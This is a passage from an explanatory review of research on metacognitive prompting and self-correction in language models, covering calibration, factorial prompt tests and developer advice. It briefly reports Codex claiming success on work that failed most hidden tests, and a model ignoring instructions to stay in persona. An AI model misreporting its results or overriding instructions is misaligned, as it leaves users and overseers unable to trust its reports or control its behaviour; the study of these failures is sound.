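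The method takes more computation than the low number of attempts suggests. Each attempt takes four calls to the model, so 1.3 attempts take about five calls, and the method took 28% longer than Self-Verification and 38% longer than Self-Refine. Oh chose these comparisons partly to see whether the gain came from monitoring or just from more computation, but they cannot separate the two. Separating them would require a version that omits the difficulty rating but spends the same time on each problem.

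Choosing a strategy also may not have helped much. The list of strategies includes both "addition and subtraction" and "addition subtraction", and both "percentage calculation" and "percentage calculations". Picking one of these gives the model very little information about how to solve a problem. If the monitoring stage helped, it may have been by making the model restate what the problem was about.

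### Brown's three phases

Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma drew on Brown's work in *Think²* (February 2026). They objected that Wang and Zhao had tested reflection on tasks that mostly require recall and basic comprehension, so the gains might come from longer answers rather than better control. They chose tasks that require a model to plan, track its progress or review an answer.

Their prompts separate Brown's phases. For a programming task, the model restates the problem and outlines a plan, then checks for syntax and logic errors as it works, and finally reviews the code against the tests it must pass. In the more elaborate maths version, the model must classify the problem, separate what it knows from what it needs to derive, and predict what kind of answer to expect, such as a positive number below 100. At the end, it checks its result against that prediction.

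For the bracket, a model could predict before calculating that the life will exceed two million cycles, because the 20 MPa stress range is below the 28 MPa that the weld class allows for two million cycles. If the model then turned the fraction upside down and got 700,000 cycles, the result would fail the check.

Elenjical and colleagues tested two models with about 8 billion weights each, Llama 3 8B (an ordinary instruction-tuned model) and Qwen3 8B (a reasoning model). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

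| Task | Llama: plain | Llama: step by step | Llama: three phases | Qwen: plain | Qwen: step by step | Qwen: three phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 80.7 | 78.0 | 69.6 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | 5.3 | 25.6 | 5.1 | 55.5 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| Writing short programs | 64.6 | 69.8 | 66.5 | 74.9 | 85.3 | 79.4 |
| Common misconceptions | 49.6 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
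| Reviewing an earlier answer | 52.9 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 79.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

The three phases lowered Llama's score on school maths by 11 points but left Qwen's almost unchanged. Elenjical and colleagues think the phases overload a model with no training in long reasoning, because it has to meet a set of formal requirements while solving the problem and loses track of the mathematics. The phases fit into what a reasoning model already does. It may even solve the problem in its own way first and then fill in the required headings, which would explain why the phases barely affected its score.

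This fits Wang and Zhao's overthinking errors, since the extra stages may get in the way on a task as simple as school maths. Yet when the same Llama model had to review an earlier answer, it gained 15 points from the three phases and 22 from the step-by-step prompt. The three phases may have helped less because their prompt for this task told the model to keep its earlier answer unless it had a clear reason to change it. That instruction guards against overcorrection, but it also makes the model more likely to keep wrong answers.

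The three phases mostly did Qwen no harm, but they didn't clearly help either. Averaged over the six tasks, Qwen scored 61.0% with the three phases, 61.5% with the step-by-step prompt and 59.3% with the plain prompt. Its best competition maths score came with the three phases, but a limit of 2,048 tokens per response probably lowered all its scores on those problems, because reasoning models often need far more. Under such a tight limit, a prompt can raise scores just by getting the model to finish sooner.

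The contrast between the models is also based on only one model of each kind, and the two come from different developers. Qwen3 8B has a setting that turns its reasoning off, so comparing it with reasoning on and off would have been a cleaner test.

Elenjical and colleagues also tested a version of Wang and Zhao's prompt, which lowered both models' school maths scores, to 74.3% for Llama and 88.4% for Qwen. But in this version the model re-evaluates its assumptions before it computes a solution, so it has no first answer to criticise. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original five stages.

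Oh did not test a plain prompt, and all three of Oh's methods may have done worse than one. Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model Oh used, scored 80.7% on school maths with a plain prompt, more than any of the three methods achieved with the newer model. The problem sets and settings differed, so the comparison is rough.

### Finding and fixing errors

The strongest results in *Think²* concern how Qwen's answers dealt with mistakes. Volunteers with at least some undergraduate education compared 580 pairs of answers without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. Each pair had one answer from the three-phase prompt and one from another prompt.

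The three-phase answers contained 24 errors, and the model went on to improve its final answer in 12 of those cases (50%). The other answers contained 43 errors, and the model improved its final answer in seven cases (16%). Elenjical and colleagues describe this as a threefold increase in successful self-correction. Most of the difference came from diagnosis. Without the phases, the model showed explicit awareness of a possible error almost as often (51%, against 63% with them), but it identified the actual flaw about half as often (28% against 58%).

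The comparison with the step-by-step prompt alone is 12 of 24 errors fixed against three of 12, and these numbers are too small to be sure of a difference. The prompts also led to errors on different questions, and some errors are easier to fix than others.

Excluding ties, the volunteers preferred the three-phase answers for trustworthiness in 84% of comparisons and for practical use in 80%. Presentation probably explains much of this preference, because the two kinds of answer were correct almost equally often (about 96% against 93%). An answer that shows a plan, a running check and a final review looks like careful work, so the ratings are better evidence of expert-like output than of accuracy.

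Elenjical and colleagues also tried using the three phases only for questions that need them. The same model first labelled each question "fast" or "slow", and only the slow ones went through the phases. Llama's score on reviewing earlier answers fell from 68.1% to 57.3%, apparently because Llama judged short questions easy and labelled them "fast". Its score on school maths did not change, which suggests that it labelled every problem "slow". Llama was poor at judging a question's difficulty before working on it, which a model has to do to decide when reflection is worthwhile.

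## Whether a model's self-check finds its errors

Every prompt with a checking stage relies on the model's ability to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. This ability, called self-monitoring, is separate from knowledge of the subject. A model without it changes right answers about as readily as wrong ones, so checking can make its work worse.

### The arithmetic of self-correction

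Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and then checks all its answers. It changes half of the 30 wrong answers and corrects half of those 15, which adds 7.5 right answers on average. It also changes 10% of the 70 right answers, making all seven wrong, so accuracy rises from 70% to 70.5%.

This check is five times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but it barely changes accuracy because there are more right answers to spoil. A check that changed 12% of the right answers instead of 10% would do harm, spoiling 8.4 of them and lowering accuracy to 69.1%.

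*The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives a general formula:

Change in accuracy = (1 − A)·h·r − A·f·d

Here A is the accuracy of the first answers, h is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and r is the share of those flagged answers that it corrects. Similarly, f is the share of right answers that the check flags by mistake, and d is the share of those flagged answers that it makes wrong. The example gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

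The same self-check can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. If it corrects 25% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, it would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 57.5%, but lower another's from 90% to 83.5%. Repeating the check does not solve this. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the rates stay fixed, accuracy approaches a limit over repeated rounds. Here the limit is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.10), or about 71.4%, for both models.

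Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted these changes for 29 open-weight models on three tests. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The table shows two of the cases.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 | 2,921 of 3,270 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 381 (35.0%) | 122 (35.0%) |
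| Right answers spoiled | 44 (19.1%) | 159 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model corrected the same share of its errors and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it had so few errors to correct.

The smaller model's gain is also less impressive than it looks. Its first answers scored only 17.4%, compared with about 80% for its predecessor in the tests by Elenjical and colleagues, so many of them were probably cut short or unreadable to the scoring software. *The Calibration Floor* warns that in small and mid-sized models, repairing an answer's format can be mistaken for self-correction.

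The wording of the check also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reviewing the same answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction to double-check lowered it least, and instructions that pushed the model to change its answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

### Calibration and discrimination

Many metacognitive prompts end by asking the model how confident it is. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Two hypothetical models, each with 70 right answers out of 100, show that confidence can have one of these properties without the other.

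| | Confidence in its 70 right answers | Confidence in its 30 wrong answers | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | Perfect | None |
| Model B | 99% | 95% | Poor | Perfect |

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of the first case, in which a model can achieve perfect calibration by always stating its overall accuracy. Model A's ratings don't show which answers to recheck. Model B is far too confident, with an average rating of 97.8%, but a user who knew its rating pattern could find every error by rechecking the answers rated below 97%.

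A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, where 0 is best. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

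Discrimination and calibration can also differ in real models. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 separated right from wrong answers fairly well (AUROC 0.811) but had a calibration error of 0.331. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a calibration error of only 0.074 on the same cases. On a set of exam questions, GPT-6 Sol made too few mistakes for anyone to measure its discrimination, a problem that will become more common as models improve.

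A checking stage can improve calibration but worsen discrimination, which is how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) describes a verification stage that reduced overconfidence by pulling all the ratings towards the model's actual accuracy. But AUROC, a measure of discrimination, fell by 0.018 to 0.064 on three of four sets of medical questions. A check needs discrimination because it is used to choose which answers to change.

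### Keep or withdraw, bet or decline

Self-monitoring can also be tested by asking a model to make choices instead of giving a number. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (April 2026), Cacioli gave 20 models 524 items based on psychology experiments. The items covered six areas, including learning invented words, interpreting other people's statements and comparing quantities. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. In one area, the model also chose beforehand whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or pass.

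The main score, the withdraw delta, is the share of its wrong answers that a model withdraws minus the share of its right answers that it withdraws. A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores +40 points. A model that keeps or withdraws every answer scores zero.

Five models, four of them Google's Gemini models, kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though it scored 100% in four of the areas. Eight models were selective, with an average delta of at least +15. The table shows some of the rankings, which exclude DeepSeek R1.

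| Model | Accuracy rank | Self-monitoring rank | Withdraw delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | +14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | 18 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | +27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | +39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | +31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 8 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | +5.1 |

A model's accuracy seems to be a very poor guide to how well it monitors itself. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and the withdraw delta was 0.16, where −1 would be a complete inversion and 0 no relationship. Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted and suggests this may be because ordinary accuracy tests do not penalise confident mistakes, so training a model to stand by every answer does not lower its score. But a true inversion would put the least accurate models at the top for self-monitoring, and GPT-5.4 nano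 is near the bottom of both rankings.

The individual ranks are also uncertain, because accurate models make few errors and each item was run only once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +93 on comparing quantities, but its accuracy there implies only two wrong answers out of 88. Without comparing quantities, its average delta would drop from +39.4 to about +26.

The invented check above has a delta at least as good as +39.4, yet it raised accuracy by only half a point. Withdrawing an answer differs from revising it, but the comparison shows how good a detector has to be before revision is worthwhile.

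On six items designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models got every one wrong, kept all their answers and bet on them. Asking a second model to check those answers would not have helped much.

### The finding of 2023

Doubts about self-checking go back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The study had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. It got only nine problems wrong at first, so its score had little room to rise. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about one percentage point on school maths, but from 75.8% to 38.1% on commonsense questions after one round.

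Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of review, but their experiments used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. With the key, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Stopping there prevented the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, which it could not avoid on its own.

Huang and colleagues found two more cases in which gains that looked like self-correction had another cause. Having three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers raised its maths score from 76.7% to 83.0%, but a simple vote among the same number of answers given without debate reached 88.2%. On a task that required the model to use certain concepts in its writing, a review had seemed to help because its prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. Once the original prompt contained the full instructions, the review lowered the score from 81.8% to 75.1%.

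*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) traced the difficulty to finding mistakes, since models could often fix an error if told where it was. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models the error locations they had identified themselves. These hints lowered the correction rate for two of them, so a hint probably has to be right to be useful.

Li also found that GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong but corrected only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and corrected 29%. But the test included only wrong answers, so GPT-3.5 may have scored high just because it tended to call any solution wrong.

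### What changed with newer models

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked, but this rarely changes their answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first answer to maths problems. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra text took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That gain is real, unlike most of the gains reported in 2023, but a prompt that asks for another check has little to add.

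The best recent evidence for self-correction comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026). They tested newer models on tasks that differ in how easily a model can verify an answer. In one task, the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding them can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The table compares this task with expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each figure is a percentage of all questions.

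| Model | Logic: corrected | Logic: spoiled | Expert questions: corrected | Expert questions: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 for logic, 2.5 for expert questions) | 3.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

When the models checked their own work on the logic task, they almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. They did so many times on the expert questions, where only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved by a statistically significant amount. At least one prompt for the first answers asked for a short answer only, so some of the gains may come from the chance to reason during the check.

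In the bracket question, a model can easily recheck the arithmetic, but checking whether FAT 28 is the right class for the weld takes the same knowledge as choosing the class.

Newer models are also still bad at judging long pieces of work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent running the same model then inspected each repair, without being able to run tests, and estimated the chance that it worked.

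| Model | Average estimate | Repairs that worked | AUROC | AUROC when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line repair an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because a later part of the program would drop the new data, and the repair did fail. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered confidence about equally for good and bad repairs, which improves calibration without helping to find the bad ones. The other two models' gains in AUROC could be due to chance. "Look for errors" is still probably a better instruction than "confirm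 that this is correct".

### The case for and against self-monitoring

Liu and colleagues concluded in their July 2026 survey that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition. They did find evidence of a weaker ability, and some of the best comes from Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025). Ackerman let models answer each question themselves or pass it to a teammate whose record they had seen, instead of asking how confident they were. Many models were more likely to pass a question to the teammate if they had previously got it wrong, even after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's length. The effect was stronger in newer models but still weak, as the partial correlation between getting a question right and choosing to answer it never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

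The survey also describes successful attempts to train models to express their uncertainty more faithfully, so the weakness may not be permanent. Changing the rating scale can also help. One study the survey cites found that when models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, over 75% of the ratings fell on three values, and that a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings.

Better reasoning has not reliably improved models' self-monitoring. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most predicted their own success better than chance. On tasks with many steps, reasoning models did no better than others, and several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which long chains of thought improved models' answers but made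 it harder for the models to assess those answers. That study tested only digit manipulation, so its findings may not apply to engineering or medicine.

These findings are consistent with each other. Models can identify their likely errors better than chance, but often not well enough for a self-check to correct more answers than it spoils.

### Checks from outside the model

An outside check uses evidence from outside the model, such as the output of a program or a value from a drawing. Its main advantage is that it can avoid flagging right answers as wrong. If the check in the first example found and fixed the same errors but never flagged a right answer, accuracy would rise from 70% to 77.5% instead of to 70.5%.

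*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with running code on 1,025 text-only problems from materials science textbooks. In the self-check, the model reviewed and then revised its answer. In the other condition, it wrote a Python program to solve the problem and based its answer on the output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from five models without built-in reasoning.

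| Model | Step by step | With self-check | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5 | 61.3 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 68.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 68.8 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.4 | 67.7 | 70.2 |

On average, the self-check lowered scores by 1.6 points, while using Python raised them by 1.5 and took far fewer extra tokens. The individual gains are small enough that some could be due to chance. This is also only partly a test of outside checks, because the program did the calculation instead of checking a finished answer.

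Among the answers that changed, self-checking improved 233 and made 342 worse. In 69.6% of the cases where it made a right answer wrong, the model had criticised something correct. Self-checking did the most damage on easy questions, where more of the first answers were right.

Running code catches slips in calculation, but if the model's formula for the bracket is inverted or uses the strength of unwelded metal, the program will run without an error message and return a wrong answer. An error in the weld class will show up only when someone compares the answer with the drawing.

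Where a check comes from therefore matters more than whether a computer runs it. When a model misreads a task, the tests it writes for its own code can contain the same mistake. This happened with Codex, which reported success on work that failed most of the hidden tests. A test written by someone else, or the measured life of a similar bracket, does not depend on how the model read the question.

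## Measuring each ingredient separately

Most of the experiments so far tested one ingredient at a time, but people usually combine them and compare the result with the bare question. This comparison can show that a long expert prompt works, but not which part of it improved the result.

### Why one comparison is not enough

Suppose an engineering firm tests a model on fatigue questions with known answers, and the model gets 50% right with the question alone and 73% right with a prompt that adds a role, context and metacognitive stages. The context alone could have produced the whole 23-point gain, and so could the stages. The role might even have lowered the score, with the other two outweighing the harm.

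Three ingredients can have seven separate effects: three individual effects, three interactions between pairs (where two ingredients together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects), and one interaction among all three that the pairs don't account for. A single difference of 23 points cannot determine all seven.

Ablation, or removing one ingredient at a time from the full prompt, is a common shortcut. It fails when two ingredients contain the same information, as the worked examples and the full text did in Çelebi and Penczynski's voting game. Removing either one changed accuracy by less than three points, so each would have looked almost useless, although the model did far worse with neither.

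An ingredient can also look unnecessary because the model happens to guess the same answer without it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes parts of a prompt and records how often the answer changes. One prompt asks how many hours two people need to finish a puzzle, and the model answered 1 in all five attempts. Without the size of the puzzle and the speed of the people, it could no longer do the calculation, so it guessed a small number of hours, and in four of the five attempts that guess was again 1.

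### Eight conditions

With role, context and stages each present or absent, a factorial test has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions.

The firm has to decide what counts as context. Every condition should include the facts of the case, such as the stress range, because no model can answer without them. The context that varies should be material the model could attempt the task without, such as the text of the fatigue standard. The role should be just a label, and the stages should contain no engineering content.

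The table shows invented results, as percentages of correct answers.

| Other ingredients | Without role | With role |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 51 |
| Stages | 54 | 54 |
| Context | 68 | 68 |
| Context and stages | 74 | 73 |

Each ingredient has four comparisons in which nothing else changes. Its average effect is the mean of the four:

Role: (1 + 0 + 0 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0

Context: (18 + 17 + 20 + 19) ÷ 4 = 18.5

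Stages: (4 + 3 + 6 + 5) ÷ 4 = 4.5

The context did most of the work, and the full prompt scored a point lower than the same prompt without the role.

The stages added 5.5 points on average when the prompt included context and 3.5 when it did not. Such an interaction would make sense, because a model that has the standard in its prompt can check its answer against the text instead of its memory.

*Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) reports a real interaction of this kind. It tested two ingredients, separately and together, on two small models that were playing characters. One was a description of the character organised by topic instead of as a story, and the other was a procedure for using that description. The procedure changed the scores little by itself but improved them more when combined with the organised description. The scores measured the quality of the role-play, so they don't show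 how large such an effect would be in engineering. With two larger models, adding both ingredients changed the average score by no more than 0.02 points, from about 8.1.

### How certain the effects are

Suppose the firm uses 200 separate tasks in each condition, or 1,600 in all. Each average effect compares four conditions with the other four, so its standard error is

¼ × √(sum of p(1 − p) ÷ 200)

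where p is the accuracy in each of the eight conditions. This comes to about 2.4 points. The 95% interval extends about 4.7 points either side of the estimate.

| Ingredient | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 0 | −4.7 to +4.7 |
| Context | +18.5 | +13.8 to +23.2 |
| Stages | +4.5 | −0.2 to +9.2 |

The effect of context is clear. The stages probably help, but the test can't rule out that they do nothing. The role's average effect was exactly zero, but this doesn't prove that the role is useless, because a true gain of 4 points would also fit these results.

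A factorial test still uses the tasks efficiently, because every answer counts towards all three averages. If the firm instead split the same 1,600 tasks four ways, between the bare question and each ingredient alone, the standard error of each effect would be about 3.5 points.

Interactions are much harder to measure. The difference between 5.5 and 3.5 points has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so these results provide almost no evidence about whether the stages work better with context. Cutting that error to one point would require more than 20 times as many tasks.

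### Using the same tasks in every condition

Much of the uncertainty comes from some tasks being harder than others. One condition may score higher just because it got easier tasks. Giving every condition the same 200 tasks prevents this.

Take the bare question, with 100 right answers out of 200, and the stages alone, with 108. If the two conditions used different tasks, the standard error of the 4-point difference would be 5.0 points. If they used the same tasks, only the answers that changed would matter. Suppose the stages corrected 14 wrong answers and spoiled six right ones. The standard error is then

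√(14 + 6 − 8² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.022

or 2.2 points, less than half as much. If all eight conditions agreed with one another as closely as these two, the standard error of the average effects would fall from 2.4 to about 1.1 points. The interval for the stages would then run from 2.4 to 6.6, and the firm could conclude that they help.

The benefit shrinks as more answers change. If the stages corrected 54 answers and spoiled 46, the gain would still be 4 points, but the standard error would return to 5.0 points. Ji and colleagues' pairs of requests with and without a role also have this advantage.

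The firm also only has to write 200 tasks instead of 1,600. But if all 200 are about welded brackets, even a very precise result may not apply to bolts.

### Six controls

A factorial test shows which ingredient made the difference but not why. For that it needs controls.

| Control | In the fatigue test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Filler of equal length | An unrelated passage as long as the fatigue standard | Any longer prompt would have done the same. |
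| Irrelevant persona | "You are a florist." | Any role would have done the same. |
| Paraphrases | Five wordings of each ingredient | The result depends on one lucky or unlucky wording. |
| Repeated samples | Five answers to each task in each condition | The model happened to answer well that time. |
| Equal computation | Plain answers that use as many tokens in total as the staged ones | The model just wrote more or tried more often. |
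| Prompts chosen on separate data | Wordings picked with 100 practice tasks, then tested on new ones | The researchers picked the luckiest prompt. |

The test needs to compare the expert persona with both an irrelevant persona and no persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant personas lowered accuracy on average, so a fatigue engineer persona could score higher than a florist persona and still do no better than the question alone.

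Researchers can also check whether an incidental persona affects the results. In *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, four prompts meant to test formatting also contained a neutral persona. The researchers ran these prompts with and without the persona and found a negligible difference, so they could treat the results as effects of formatting.

Paraphrases matter because different wordings of the same request often get different responses, as Google's *Prompt design strategies* points out. But trying many variants does not necessarily separate the effects of each ingredient. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) combined four personas, three phrasings and three settings for steering the model's activations. It ran 20 of the 36 combinations, leaving out those that changed both the phrasing and the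 steering. The paper says its grid shows whether a result survives reasonable changes to the prompt, but not which component was responsible for a difference between two variants.

Repeated samples help most when the conditions are tested on the same tasks. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 easy tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of 100 hard ones. Taking five answers per task instead of one lowers the standard error of its overall score only from 3.5 to 3.0 points, because most of the variance comes from which tasks the test contains. If two prompts are tested on the same tasks and work equally well, taking five answers instead of one lowers the standard error of the difference between them from 3.0 to 1.3 points. Google advises developers to repeat evaluations with the same configuration to see how much the responses vary.

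Equal computation is harder to arrange with reasoning models, which adjust how much they think. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the effort setting is the main way to trade intelligence against speed and cost, and higher effort often produces excellent checking. A fair test therefore compares a staged prompt with the plain question at whatever effort setting uses the same amount of computation.

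The last control guards against mistaking luck for a real gain when the best of many prompts is picked. In the earlier best-of-24 calculation, luck added as much as 5.6 points.

The firm should also have someone score the same answers for expert depth, which a role can raise without changing accuracy.

### A partial test from KAIST

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) carried out part of such a test in *Exploring Modular Prompt Design for Emotion and Mental Health Recognition*. They first broke 54 prompts from 30 publications into their components. Of these prompts, 22 gave the model a role, 11 supplied knowledge about the subject and 7 included worked examples.

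They then tested four versions of the task instruction (none, a clear one, an emotional one and a technical one), each with and without an expert persona. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters each classified 200 texts from each of five datasets on emotions, stress, depression and suicide risk. The table averages the published accuracies over all models and datasets.

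| Task instruction | No persona | Expert persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 49.4% |
| Clear | 50.6% | 49.5% |
| Emotional | 48.8% | 48.4% |
| Technical | 49.3% | 49.0% |

On average, adding the persona made almost no difference without a task instruction and slightly lowered performance with one. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the paper reports no significance tests.

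The persona changed accuracy by more than the averages on the task of rating the severity of a person's suicide risk. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 29.5% to 33.9% with no task instruction, but lowered it from 40.0% to 36.5% with the clear instruction. It also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with the other two instructions. Gemini's results were mixed.

The prompts may explain GPT-4o's pattern. In the paper's example for this dataset, the input is a post and a list of five labels, such as "supportive" and "ideation", with no question. Only the task instruction explains that the labels form a scale of suicide severity. The persona mentions mental health analysis, which gives the model a clue about the task but adds nothing once the instruction is there. Kim, Kim and colleagues recommend the expert persona for predicting suicide risk, but for GPT-4o their results support that only when the prompt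 doesn't explain the task.

The paper also reports that the technical instruction raised F1 on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, by 5.9 points for GPT-4o and 5.2 for Gemini. This is probably a copying error. For both models, the accuracy and F1 behind this claim are the clear instruction's figures, with accuracy and F1 swapped. The paper's chart shows gains of only about 2 points. The error also makes the technical row above slightly unreliable.

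This study usefully tests a role against a description of the task, but it leaves out most of what a factorial test of expert prompts needs. The instructions mainly restated the task in different tones. The researchers did not vary definitions of the conditions, worked examples or self-checking, although every prompt asked for a confidence score. The persona also included an instruction to analyse subtle emotional cues, so it combined a role with guidance.

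No published experiment seems to have crossed all three ingredients in a technical field as of December 2026. One may exist under different terms, since researchers use many names for these parts of a prompt. Çelebi and Penczynski came close by varying context, a role line and the amount of reasoning, but they did not vary self-checks, and their task was sorting text.

### What the developers advise

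Model developers publish their own prompting advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers current models up to Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers GPT-6 Astra and the smaller models in its family. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* does not specify a model version. Google also has a more specific guide for Gemini 3, which is not its newest generation.

| Developer | Role | Context | Self-checks |
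|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Set one to focus behaviour and tone. | Explain the purpose of instructions and add examples. | Ask for a check against stated criteria, except with Claude Opus 5. |
| OpenAI | No advice to assign an expert role | Audit skills and instruction files for text that could mislead the model. | Match the amount of testing to the size of the change. |
| Google | Put any role in the system instructions. | Supply it, and say so if it is the only source the model may use. | Ask the model to review its reasoning and check its answer. |

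Anthropic has toned down its claims about roles, and they are now closer to what the experiments found. In earlier documentation, it called role prompting the most powerful use of a system prompt and listed "enhanced accuracy" as a benefit in work such as legal analysis and financial modelling. In the current section on roles, it mentions only behaviour and tone, though it says that even one sentence makes a difference.

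By contrast, Google's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for general users, still defines a persona as the expertise the AI should draw from. Its example is a seasoned advertising writer, for whom style is much of the expertise. The Gemini 3 guide warns that the model sometimes stays in its persona even when that means ignoring instructions. This is consistent with the broken rules that Ji and colleagues counted, although a model could also break them for other reasons.

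The companies agree most about context. Anthropic compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the firm's norms. Google gives the example of a router with a blinking yellow light. The model offers generic advice about restarting the router, but when the prompt includes the manual, it gives the manual's advice for that light, which is to check the Ethernet cable.

But more context is not always better. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, and that unclear or conflicting guidance may make it stop early. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, for its more advanced models. Standing instructions may be easier to cut than facts about a case, because a better model can work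 out a sensible procedure but can't guess facts such as a stress range.

The advice on self-checks varies more. Anthropic states that asking Claude to verify its answer against test criteria catches errors reliably, especially in coding and mathematics. Answers in those fields are often easy to check, but the guide gives no figures for how many right answers such checks make wrong. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic recommends deleting these instructions because the model already checks its work well and asking again wastes time and tokens. OpenAI similarly describes GPT-6 Astra as thorough by default and offers a prompt that limits repeated testing.

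For Gemini 3, Google suggests a prompt that tells the model to check, before answering, that it has the information or ability it needs, and to reply "No Info" and stop if it doesn't. This addresses invented details more directly than a review at the end, provided the model can detect what it lacks.

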